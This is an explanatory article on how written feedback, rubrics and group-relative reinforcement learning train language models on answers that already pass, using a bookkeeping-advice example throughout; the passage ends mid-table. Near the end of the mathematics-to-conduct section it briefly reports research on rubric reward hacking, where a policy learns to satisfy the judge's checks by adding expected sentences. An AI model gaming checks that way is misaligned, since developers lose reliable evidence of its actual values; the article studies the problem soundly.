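# Useful written feedback on AI model answers that are already acceptable

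## What counts as an acceptable answer, and what can be said about one?

Written feedback on a language model's answer is a comment on it by a person or another model. Developers use these comments, alongside scores and rankings, to train the models behind chat assistants. Their most obvious use is to correct mistakes. But many answers from a current model already do what the developer wanted, and it is much less obvious what a comment on one of those should contain, or whether the model would learn anything important from it.

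### How a model learns after pretraining

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, it predicts tokens across a huge text collection, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, to reduce the errors. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. Lambert gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). When given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B, fresh from pretraining, named George W. Bush, then continued with mentions of the governor of Florida and John McCain, along with stray web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

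That further training is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. Hired labelers wrote the examples for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, as Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models*. People do less work in the next stage, where they look at two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better. Two answers and that judgment form a preference pair. Developers use many pairs to train a reward model, a second network that predicts as a single number how well people would like an answer.

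Reinforcement learning then puts the number to work. The model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an update makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, written π(y|x): the probability it gives to answer y when the prompt is x. One answer sampled from the policy during training is a rollout. Several common methods sample a group of rollouts per prompt and compare each score with the group's average. How far a rollout lies above or below that average is its advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update (so a group in which every rollout scores the same has nothing to teach). Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual objective as

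$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and training a policy hard enough against it will produce answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, drops the reward model and updates the policy directly from the pairs.

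This method works well. Türkoğlu notes that InstructGPT's labelers preferred its 1.3-billion-weight version to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, although only about 40 people, most of them English speakers, supplied the judgements. But Borges, Tandon and colleagues point out in *Let Me Teach You* (2023) that a preference pair, which records only that "A is better than B", reveals little about how good either answer is or how to improve one.

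Rubrics keep more of the detail. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer, and the score is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here w is the weight of criterion c, and s is the mark that answer y earns on it. A language model acting as judge usually gives the marks. Lambert reprints a rubric for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts. Half of its ten items are hard rules, such as listing exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. The other half are looser principles, such as using engaging language. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preferences and rubrics are the two dominant forms of supervision for answers that no program can check.

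A rubric normally covers one prompt or domain, while a constitution is a written statement of the values and conduct a developer wants from a model across all of them. Anthropic's model, Claude, uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to generate training material, including answers that fit the document and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic replaced an earlier list of standalone principles with this longer text to explain the reasons behind the conduct it asks for, and wrote it mainly for Claude to read. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec, the company's equivalent, is written primarily for people.

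Constitutions also first brought written comments into training on a large scale. In the original method, constitutional AI, the model writes a critique of its own answer based on one principle, then revises the answer to address the critique. Supervised fine-tuning then uses these revisions as training data.

### Three things a pass can mean

An acceptable answer meets the stated pass criterion for its prompt, whether or not a better answer exists. Somebody has to state the criterion because the same text can pass under one and fail under another. In an example from the Model Spec, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer sets out the plan, while the violating answer first raises ethical questions the user ought to consider. A reviewer who had never read the Spec might well pass both.

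Suppose a user's manager wants them to record a January sale in December so that the team meets its target. The model advises against it because it may be illegal, and suggests talking to the manager. The rubric for this prompt has three criteria: the answer advises against the December entry (weight 5), gives a reason (3) and offers a practical next step (2). The answer scores 10 out of 10. If the developer adds a fourth criterion, "identifies who would be harmed", with weight 3, the same answer scores 10 out of 13.

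An answer can get full marks in three different situations. It may be as good as it can be, in which case asking for any change is a mistake. It may be sound but improvable, because it lacks something the criterion didn't mention. Or it may be right for a poor reason. If the model had advised against the entry because December is a busy month for the accounts department, its answer would still have got full marks under the three-item rubric, which requires a reason but not a good one.

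Correct answers with poor reasons are common, at least where researchers have measured them. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judge models that write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. They compared these critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. The correct pick came with a flawed critique 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small open model. In one example, a judge rightly preferred the first of two answers about the French Revolution but called both factually correct, missing the errors that the human critic had found in the second. With only two options, a model can often be right by luck. On mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely, Wang and colleagues found almost no such mismatch.

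*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that, across three models of seven or eight billion weights, 50–69% of correct final answers rested on flawed reasoning. Even on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the range was 44–63%. These rates are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding of almost no such mismatch. Stricter grading probably explains part of the gap, since the small-model study counted any reasoning trace that scored below 0.8 as flawed, while Wang and colleagues had a judge compare each solution with a correct one. The problems and most of the models also differed. All these models are now old, and the rates depend heavily on how strictly the examiner judges reasoning. Still, a correct result is weak evidence of good reasoning when there are few possible results.

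Advice about the sales record is close to that situation, because the model can say do it, don't, or it depends. A poor reason may do no harm on the current prompt, but a model that gives the right output in training for unintended reasons can behave in unintended ways in new situations. OpenAI lists this problem among the causes of gaps between its models and the Model Spec.

For this reason, tests of moral judgement have begun to assess more than the verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) pairs 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 criteria for what a model's reasoning should include or avoid. Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks did not predict their scores on it. In February 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argued in *Nature* that plausible moral advice does not establish moral competence, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham,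 one of whose researchers co-wrote the paper.

### Five kinds of comment

Education researchers have long divided feedback into verification, which tells the learner whether an answer is right, and elaboration, which is everything else. Shute's 2008 review of the field, which *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises, concluded that effective feedback contains both. On a passing answer the verification takes one word. A reviewer who wants to add something has roughly five options:

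1. Confirmation. The reviewer reports that the answer passes, perhaps with praise.
2. An explanation of why it passes. The reviewer points to the feature that made the answer good, for example that the user came away with a practical step to take.
3. A criticism of a remaining flaw, with or without an instruction for fixing it.
4. A comparison with a better answer. The reviewer sets the two side by side and names the difference.
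5. A full rewrite. The reviewer supplies the better answer and may leave the model to work out what changed.

These kinds of feedback overlap in practice, and one sentence can belong to two of them. Drawing on the education literature, Borges and colleagues sort the content of feedback into the learner's status (what was right or wrong), the goal (a correct or example answer), procedure (instructions for the next attempt) and peripheral background. Confirmation and explanation both describe status favourably. A criticism describes it unfavourably and often adds procedure. A rewrite supplies only the goal, and a comparison supplies both goal and status. Borges and colleagues say they had not tested whether these differences affect what a model learns.

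Classifications of feedback can lack a category for praise. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) adapted an older classification to teachers' comments on essays. It removed the categories for plain right-or-wrong feedback, because open-ended writing has no single correct answer, and added one for praise, because praise is so common in comments on writing. Users of chat assistants also give praise. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes positive feedback in conversations as the user confirming that the model did a good job, possibly with thanks, and reports that negative feedback was far more diverse.

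How much of a comment reaches the model depends on the training method. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) order the methods by how much they compress the feedback. They range from methods that show the model the full text of the critique during training to methods that reduce the whole judgement to a single number.

### Four comments on the sales record

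Imagine that four reviewers read the model's answer about the January sale. All four agree that it passes. Each writes one comment.

The comment "Great answer" doesn't suggest any change. At most, it encourages the model to answer similar prompts in the same way, and it doesn't specify whether the praise is for the refusal to endorse the entry, the mention of the law, the suggestion to talk to the manager, or the length.

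The comment "Open more warmly" would change the first sentence or two and leave the advice, the reason and the next step as they are. Lambert illustrates this kind of difference with two answers that give mostly the same practical advice to a user panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt version tells them they'll be fine, and to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm version first acknowledges the stress, then recommends a practice run and some rest.

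The comment "The stronger reason is that people who rely on the accounts would be misled, which also covers cases where it is legal" keeps the answer's verdict but changes the reason for it from the law to the effect on other people. The change matters if the user replies that the company's lawyer has approved the entry. A model that objected only to illegality would then have no objection left, but the concern about misleading people would still apply.

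"It never asked whether the contract was signed in December, which could change the advice." This reviewer wants the model to change its procedure, either by finding out the missing fact before advising or by making the advice depend on it. Of the four comments, only this one allows for a different verdict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) reviewed evaluations of moral competence in language models and found that they concentrate on verdicts and seldom check whether a model notices that it needs more information.

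### Values or style

The third comment looks like a lesson in values and the second like a lesson in style, but training does not keep the two separate. A model's values can mean the considerations that carry weight in its decisions, including decisions in situations it never met in training. Style is wording, tone, length and format. Suppose a developer trains the model on the third comment, and it begins to mention people who rely on the accounts. It may now give weight to whether anyone is misled, or it may have learned to include a sentence that reviewers like to see in answers about bookkeeping. Both outcomes can produce identical text on the original prompt.

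Researchers disagree about how much post-training can change beyond style. The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mostly selects the format in which it talks to users. Lambert rejects this. He accepts that preference training is largely about style and subtle preferences, but he points out that base models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning learn to produce long chains of reasoning and then do better on a range of reasoning tests. That is good evidence that post-training can change more than style, but it comes from problems with checkable answers, where poor reasoning usually leads to a wrong result and a low score. The sales record has no such check. Anthropic expects that a model which understands why its developers want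 some conduct will apply the principle more widely than one that follows a rule, and the reviewer who offered "the stronger reason" had the same expectation on a smaller scale. We can't tell from the original prompt alone whether comments on answers that already pass can teach values in this sense or mostly reward a change of style, which is an empirical question.

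## Why do scores stop teaching when nearly every answer passes?

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is one of the most common training methods that compare each answer's score with the average of its group. These methods produce no training signal when every answer in the group gets the same score. If that score is the highest possible, the prompt is saturated.

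### How the advantage reaches zero

Say the policy writes a group of G answers, and answer i gets the score r. Its advantage is that score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation σ:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Training applies the same advantage to every token of the answer, making the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

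Suppose eight answers to a mathematics problem are each scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If seven are right, the mean is 0.875 and σ is 0.33. Each right answer gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65, so the single failure weighs as much as the seven successes together. If all eight are right, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. (Programs add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Only the KL penalty still acts on that prompt.

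Older methods such as PPO have the same problem as GRPO. They train a second network to predict the score, then subtract that prediction, rather than the group's mean, from the actual score. Once the network correctly predicts a pass every time, the difference is zero.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong scores the update from one prompt is exactly

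$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here k is the number of right answers, and the two s terms are the average directions in which the weights would move to make the right and the wrong answers more likely. The update grows with σ even though the advantage formula divides by σ. When seven of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.38. These seven advantages add up to 2.65, which averaged over all eight answers is 0.33, the value of σ. With four right and four wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the same calculation gives 0.5, the largest value possible. The update shrinks as more of the answers agree, and it is zero when all are right or all are wrong.

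If each answer passes independently with probability p, all G pass with probability p to the power G:

| Pass rate | All 8 pass | All 16 pass | All 64 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

At a 99% pass rate, more than nine in ten groups of eight answers contain no failures and so provide no training signal. Larger groups are more likely to include a failure, but they take more compute to generate, and a single failure among 64 answers gives a standard deviation (σ) of only 0.12.

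Silent groups are common. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, using Llama 3.1 8B's success rates on 215,608 problems, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 28–45% in real training runs on models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Both figures include groups in which every answer is wrong, and for one of the small models in He and colleagues' study, these were more common than groups in which every answer is right (25% of groups against 15%). As a model improves, more of the silent groups are ones in which every answer is right. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports the same pattern outside mathematics, in agents that operate a phone, where the loss of training signal was worst when the average score was close to 1.

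The usual remedy, part of a method called DAPO, is to discard groups whose answers all get the same score and sample other prompts until the batch is full. In He and colleagues' comparison, this raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 65.0% to 68.3%, but required 1.8 times as much sampling. This is sensible for a developer with plenty of harder prompts, but it also discards acceptable answers that could be better, or that are right for a poor reason, because they score the same as answers that need no change.

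### Training only on solved problems

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, asked whether such prompts can still be useful. They sampled eight answers to each MATH training problem and kept only the roughly 4,300 problems for which all eight were right. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on these problems alone, and tested the models on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. The table gives the average scores.

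| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Plain GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions | 27.51 | 35.62 |
| GRPO, irrelevant information added to prompts | 28.05 | 39.26 |
| GRPO, prompts rephrased | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| GRPO, higher sampling temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| GRPO, deliberately wrong answers added | 31.53 | 41.22 |
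| GRPO, reward-model score added | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| GRPO, judge's score for reasoning added | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| GRPO, judge's score for diversity added | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| GRPO, two artificial zeros added | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| GRPO, three artificial zeros added | 30.70 | 35.87 |

Plain GRPO still improved the larger model by three points. This is possible because a model can get a problem right eight times out of eight and still fail it sometimes. A problem with a true pass rate of 95% passes the eight-out-of-eight filter about two times in three, and will produce some failures later.

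Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, did not improve either model. It fixed 25 answers on the MATH test and broke 25 others. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, it fixed 33 and broke 67. Good examples alone were not enough when a model could already produce good answers.

Deliberately wrong answers worked best. For each saturated problem, the policy wrote two of the eight answers under an extra instruction to solve the problem as a student with one specific, subtle and plausible misconception, not mention the misconception, and end with a wrong result. With six right answers and two wrong ones, each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Yang and colleagues repeated the 1.7B experiment with three random seeds and still found a gain, averaging 29.4 for plain GRPO and 32.0 with the wrong answers, with a spread of about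 half a point. There was also a gain when only 40% of the training problems were saturated. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was just 0.7 points, and instruction following got worse on both tests. Most of the other rows in the table come from single runs, so I wouldn't read much into one-point differences between them.

### A contrast has to be about something

Yang and colleagues also varied how they made the wrong answers. In the crudest version, they took a correct solution, kept the reasoning and swapped in a wrong final result. This restores the advantages as well as a real mistake does, but the averages fell below plain GRPO's, to 27.70 and 33.38, and the larger model's score on AIME 2025 dropped from 27.4 to 4.0. The advantage applies to every token, so the update made the sound reasoning less likely along with the wrong result. A middle version, in which the model continued a given opening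 towards a wrong result, scored in between (30.29 and 37.31).

The artificial zeros are an even purer test. Here Yang and colleagues added k zeros to the list of scores before computing the mean and standard deviation, with no answers behind them. All eight correct answers then get the same positive advantage,

$$A_{+}(k) = \sqrt{\frac{k\,(G+k-1)}{G\,(G+k)}}$$

which grows with k. For groups of eight it is 0.33 with one zero, 0.47 with two, 0.58 with three and 0.97 with eight. The 4B model's average scores were 36.60, 32.90, 35.87 and 32.36, all below the 38.74 of plain GRPO.

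If the policy always passes, its eight answers are a random sample of everything it writes on that prompt. Pushing up every answer by the same amount has no effect on average, because the probabilities must still sum to one. The update is then only sampling noise, which grows with the advantage.

If the policy does fail now and then, eight passes are a sample of its successes only, and making those answers more likely does raise the pass rate. That may be why made-up scores did better in another study, where He and colleagues added artificial lower scores to all-correct groups while training a 1.5-billion-weight model on problems of medium difficulty. Accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.8%, with a spread of about 1.5 points over five runs. Doing the same for all-wrong groups gave twice the gain. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a related trick. It replaces the group's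 mean with a cautious estimate that is 0.9 after eight passes out of eight, so each pass keeps a small positive advantage. The full method matched or beat GRPO with about 48% less computation, but it also changes how many answers the policy samples and keeps, so it is hard to attribute much of that result to this trick.

A non-zero advantage is therefore necessary, but the answers must also differ in a way that is relevant to what the developer wants the model to learn.

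### Finding the failures a model still makes

An invented misconception may not be one the model actually has. Two other groups looked for failures closer to its own behaviour.

Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, changed the sampling. At each step their method takes the five most probable next tokens, drops any with a probability below 3%, and picks among the rest with equal chances. Half of a group of sixteen answers comes from this exploratory sampling and half from the ordinary kind. The variance of the combined scores is

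$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{a}^2 + \sigma_{b}^2\right) + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mu_{a} - \mu_{b}\right)^2$$

where a and b are the two halves and μ is the mean score of each. If all the ordinary answers pass and six of the eight exploratory ones do, σ is 0.33, the same as for seven passes in eight. Liang and colleagues suggest that varied solutions restore the signal even when all of them are correct, but their formula gives zero in that case. The method works only if exploration causes some failures.

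After training on MATH, Qwen3-4B got 41.7% of AIME 2025 problems right, against 26.6% with plain GRPO. On a harder training set the gain shrank to about two points, as you'd expect if saturation was the problem. But when Yang and colleagues tried the method on their solved problems, it helped the 1.7B model (30.91) and hurt the 4B one (36.79). The set-ups differ in ways that could matter. Liang and colleagues used all of MATH, larger groups, and answers of up to 12,000 tokens for the 4B model, while Yang and colleagues capped answers at 4,096. Still, the method can't be relied on yet, because it gained fifteen points on AIME 2025 in one laboratory and lost seventeen in the other.

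Failure-prefix conditioning looks for the model's real mistakes. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, had a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model answer each of 7,500 MATH problems 128 times. It never failed on 2,455 of them. On another 2,147 it failed between one and seven times. From each of these they took one wrong solution, cut it off at the point from which the model would reach the right result about half the time, and trained the model to carry on from there. The problem is the same as before, but the model now starts from its own mistake, and the group is close to an even split. (Beliaev does the reverse for problems that a model almost never solves in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), giving it the opening of a correct solution and adjusting the length to keep success near 50%.)

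The average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same 2,147 problems gave 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new medium-difficulty problems gave 44.0%. Kim and colleagues also tested how well the model continued partial solutions. When they gave it the first 30% of a wrong solution, its accuracy dropped by 6.5 points, compared with 12 for the starting model, so it had become better at recovering from early mistakes. The first 30% of a correct solution raised its accuracy by 12 points, compared with 20 for the starting model, which suggests it had also become a little less likely to follow correct reasoning it was given.

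I find this the most convincing of the three methods because the contrast comes from errors the model actually makes and there is direct evidence that a skill changed. However, finding the errors took 960,000 answers, and the 2,455 problems with no failures contributed nothing.

### Small differences near the top of a scale

Replacing pass-or-fail with a rubric or a judge's mark can make the problem harder to notice without solving it, because eight answers will then rarely get identical scores.

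Dividing by σ removes the scale of the score differences. If seven answers get 10 out of 10 and one gets 9.9, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, exactly as for seven passes and one failure. Similarly, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) shows that scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 get much the same advantages as 0, 0.5 and 1. The effect is limited with pass-or-fail scores, because a mixed group of up to sixteen answers has a σ of at least 0.24, as *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes. Continuous scores have no such minimum. The Dr. GRPO variant leaves out the division, which keeps small differences small and led to faster improvement in a side experiment in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*.

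The same arithmetic applies to any extra score added on top of a pass. Yang and colleagues gave their reward-model and judge scores half the weight of correctness. When all eight answers in a group are correct, correctness adds the same constant to each, so the extra score alone determines which answers the model learns to prefer, and its lower weight makes no difference. This helps if the score tracks quality, as the reward model's apparently did. The diversity score rewarded answers for differing from the others in their group, and both models did worse with it than with plain GRPO. A rubric for advice to users could fail in the same way, because once every answer meets the important criteria, a minor one about tone may determine the whole update.

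### From mathematics to conduct

Almost all of this evidence comes from problems with an answer key. Researchers can use the key to confirm that a deliberately wrong solution is wrong, and to find the one failure in 128 attempts with no extra effort. Yang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their methods carry over to open-ended tasks, where correctness is harder to verify.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to the manager who wants a January sale in the December accounts. All eight advise against it, give a reason and offer a next step, so each scores 10 out of 10 and the advantages are all zero. It's easy to make them nonzero by adding a bad answer, such as one that recommends the December entry because everyone does it. But if the model never gives that advice anyway, the training mostly discourages something the model doesn't do.

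The closer parallel to a subtle misconception is an answer that reaches the right verdict for a worse reason, such as that an auditor might notice. An answer key wouldn't mark it wrong, so someone has to judge correctly that fear of auditors is a worse reason than the harm to people who rely on the accounts. Reviewers could easily disagree about less clear cases, such as whether an answer should ask when the customer signed the contract or give its advice straight away. If they label the better answer as the failure, the update is just as strong but in the wrong direction.

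The experiment with swapped results suggests a further risk. When an answer fails only because of the reason it gives, its negative advantage also applies to its sound verdict and useful next step. The passing answers offset this only as far as they make the same points in similar words.

Some parts should transfer. A few failures of conduct, such as recommending the false entry, are plain enough for a judge to find reliably, so a developer could search for rare cases of them and train the model to recover. There is also some evidence from open-ended tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 4,000 real user prompts, each with its own rubric. When a larger model couldn't tell which of two of Qwen's answers was better, it added a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. The trained model averaged 51.96 on three instruction-following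 benchmarks, against 50.51 when trained with the original prompts and rubrics and 49.12 before training.

That is a modest gain, and it is in the ability to meet many requirements at once. Asking for the advice about the sale in under eighty words, with a draft email to the manager, would make the eight answers differ again, but it wouldn't make the model more likely to consider who is misled. Adding a criterion about that would be more relevant, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy learns to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which may not serve the rubric's intended goal. In that work the gains were concentrated in criteria that check whether something is present, and the model could easily pass this one by adding a sentence about the people who rely on the accounts.

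For conduct, then, the useful contrast will often be between an acceptable answer and a better one, and someone has to be able to tell which is better. The group may also not include a better answer. If none of the eight answers asks about the contract date, rescoring them won't teach the model to ask, but a reviewer can write that question down.

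## How does a written comment change a model?

A written comment, such as a note that the answer should have asked about the contract date, doesn't change a model's weights by itself. A training method first has to convert the comment into a form it can use for training, such as a new answer to imitate or marks on particular words. Researchers designed most of these methods to repair wrong answers, so it matters what each one does with an answer that is already acceptable.

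### Imitating the revision

The simplest route uses the comment as an instruction for a rewrite. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, called this imitation learning from language feedback and tried it on summaries of Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 wrote a summary, and a paid annotator described its single most important shortcoming. The model then wrote five revisions with the comment in view and chose the one it rated most likely to have dealt with the comment. Finally, supervised fine-tuning trained GPT-3 to maximise

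$$\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

where x is the post and y* the chosen revision. The comment doesn't appear in this formula. It influenced the text that GPT-3 learned to reproduce, and then dropped out.

Fine-tuning on the revisions matched or beat fine-tuning on summaries the annotators wrote. When a reward model also picked the best of 64 samples, evaluators preferred the chosen summary to the human one 50.8% of the time.

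The annotators had to name a shortcoming even if the summary was fine, so every summary got a revision. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of every token in that revision, including the parts the comment never mentioned. If the comment is just "Great answer", the revision will be a copy or a paraphrase, and training on it adds mostly noise. A developer who picks revisions by preference may also end up picking long ones. Evaluators preferred the longest of the five revisions to a random one 65% of the time, but preferred the model's choice to a random one only 56% of the time.

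### The same model with and without the comment

Self-distillation trains a model to produce without feedback what it produces when it has read the feedback. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a version called SDPO that doesn't need a rewrite at all. The model answers a prompt and receives feedback, such as an error message. The same model then rereads its answer with the feedback added to the prompt, and computes how likely each token now looks. The model with the feedback is the teacher, the model without it is the student, and training pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's:

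$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here f is the feedback and y with the subscript <t is the part of the answer before token t. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The bar means the teacher stays fixed during the step, so the student moves towards the teacher.

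Differentiating this loss gives an ordinary reinforcement-learning update in which every possible next token v has its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The update is the difference between the model's predictions with and without the comment. Suppose the answer about the January sale so far reads "You shouldn't, because it would be", and the model gives the next word a 60% probability of being "illegal" and a 10% probability of being "misleading". When the prompt includes the comment about people who rely on the accounts, these probabilities become 20% and 50%. The advantages, which are the changes in natural log probability, are −1.10 for "illegal" and +1.61 for "misleading".

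If the comment "Great answer" doesn't change the model's predictions, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. "Open more warmly" changes the predictions in the first sentence and barely affects the rest, so the model learns a warmer opening. The comment about the contract date can teach the model to ask a question even though the answer contains none to reward. The advantages also cover tokens the model didn't write, so a question can become more likely at the point where the answer starts to give advice.

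Self-distillation needs neither failures nor a group of answers, so in principle it suits saturated prompts. One of Hübotter and colleagues' illustrations starts from an acceptable answer. The prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and Qwen3-8B writes one that does. The feedback is "Don't include n", and the teacher's predictions differ from the student's only around the part of the code that sets the upper limit. But the original prompt didn't ask for n to be left out, so training on this comment would make the model more likely to omit it for users who want it included. A comment used this way therefore has to be right for everyone who might send the prompt.

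In the main experiments, SDPO skips the feedback on passing answers and shows the teacher the answer itself, labelled as a correct solution. A teacher that can copy the answer will assign its tokens a higher probability, so training probably just makes the student more likely to repeat what it wrote. This fits a related test by Hübotter and colleagues, in which including the model's original attempt in the teacher's prompt made the student's predictions much less varied and lowered its accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%.

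On 131 recent programming-contest problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers, which is close to Scheurer and colleagues' method, reached 42.7%. SDPO still beat GRPO when each answer's advantages were averaged into one number, so some of the gain came from the feedback's content and not just from applying it to specific parts of the answer. SDPO needs a model that can use feedback, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether SDPO works for open-ended text.

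### Scoring the revised answer

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, let the model write the revision and then score it. The model answers, reads a critique and answers again. Training then makes the second answer more or less likely as a first response, with the critique removed:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(y') - \bar{R}_0)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big]$$

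R(y′) is the revision's score, and R̄₀ is the average score of the first answers to that prompt. The last factor is the direction in which the model's weights move to make the revision more likely. If a quarter of the first answers pass, a revision that passes gets a coefficient of +0.75 and one that fails gets −0.25. Song and colleagues subtract the first answers' average because subtracting the revisions' average would give zero whenever the critiques fixed every answer.

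If all the first answers pass, however, their average is 1. A revision that also passes then gets a weight of zero, however much better it is, and one that fails because of the critique gets −1. In most of the experiments, the exchange ended once an answer passed. With a finer score, a better revision would get a positive weight. For example, with the fourth criterion, "identifies who would be harmed", the answer about the January sale scores 10 out of 13, or 0.77. If all the first answers score 0.77 and a revision gets full marks, its weight is +0.23.

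A second method adds a term that trains the model to predict the critique of its answer. This term doesn't depend on the score, so it could still train the model on a passing answer if someone wrote a critique of it. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B's first answers, which it gave without any critique.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
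| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing, out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

A model that was shown critiques and rewarded for both answers scored only 35.2% on its first attempt at the logic puzzles, so it had learned to use critiques but not to do without them. Telling the model only whether its answer was correct also worked less well than giving it the full critique.

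The critic was Qwen3-235B, about thirty times the size of the learner, so some of these gains may just be knowledge passed down from a stronger model. The writing results are the most relevant to acceptable answers, because a passable story can still score higher. The model that scored best on WritingBench had trained only on stories, which suggests some transfer to other kinds of writing. But language models scored the writing, so a higher score could mean better writing or writing closer to the kind those models rate highly.

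### A better teacher can make the student worse

SDPO assumes that the model does better when it has read the feedback. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved that this isn't enough. Even with a better teacher, a small step towards it can lower the student's average score. For SDPO's loss, an idealised step of size η changes the average score J by

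$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left(r(y),\, \log \frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_S(y)}\right)$$

where S is the student, T the teacher and r(y) the score of answer y. The covariance is positive if the answers that the teacher favours more than the student does tend to be the high-scoring ones. The proof uses a case with three possible answers. The table applies it to the sales record with invented numbers and a step of 0.1.

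| Reason given | Score | Student | Teacher | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People would be misled | 1 | 10% | 50% | 12.8% |
| It may be illegal | 0.5 | 50% | 5% | 43.2% |
| December is a busy month | 0 | 40% | 45% | 44.0% |
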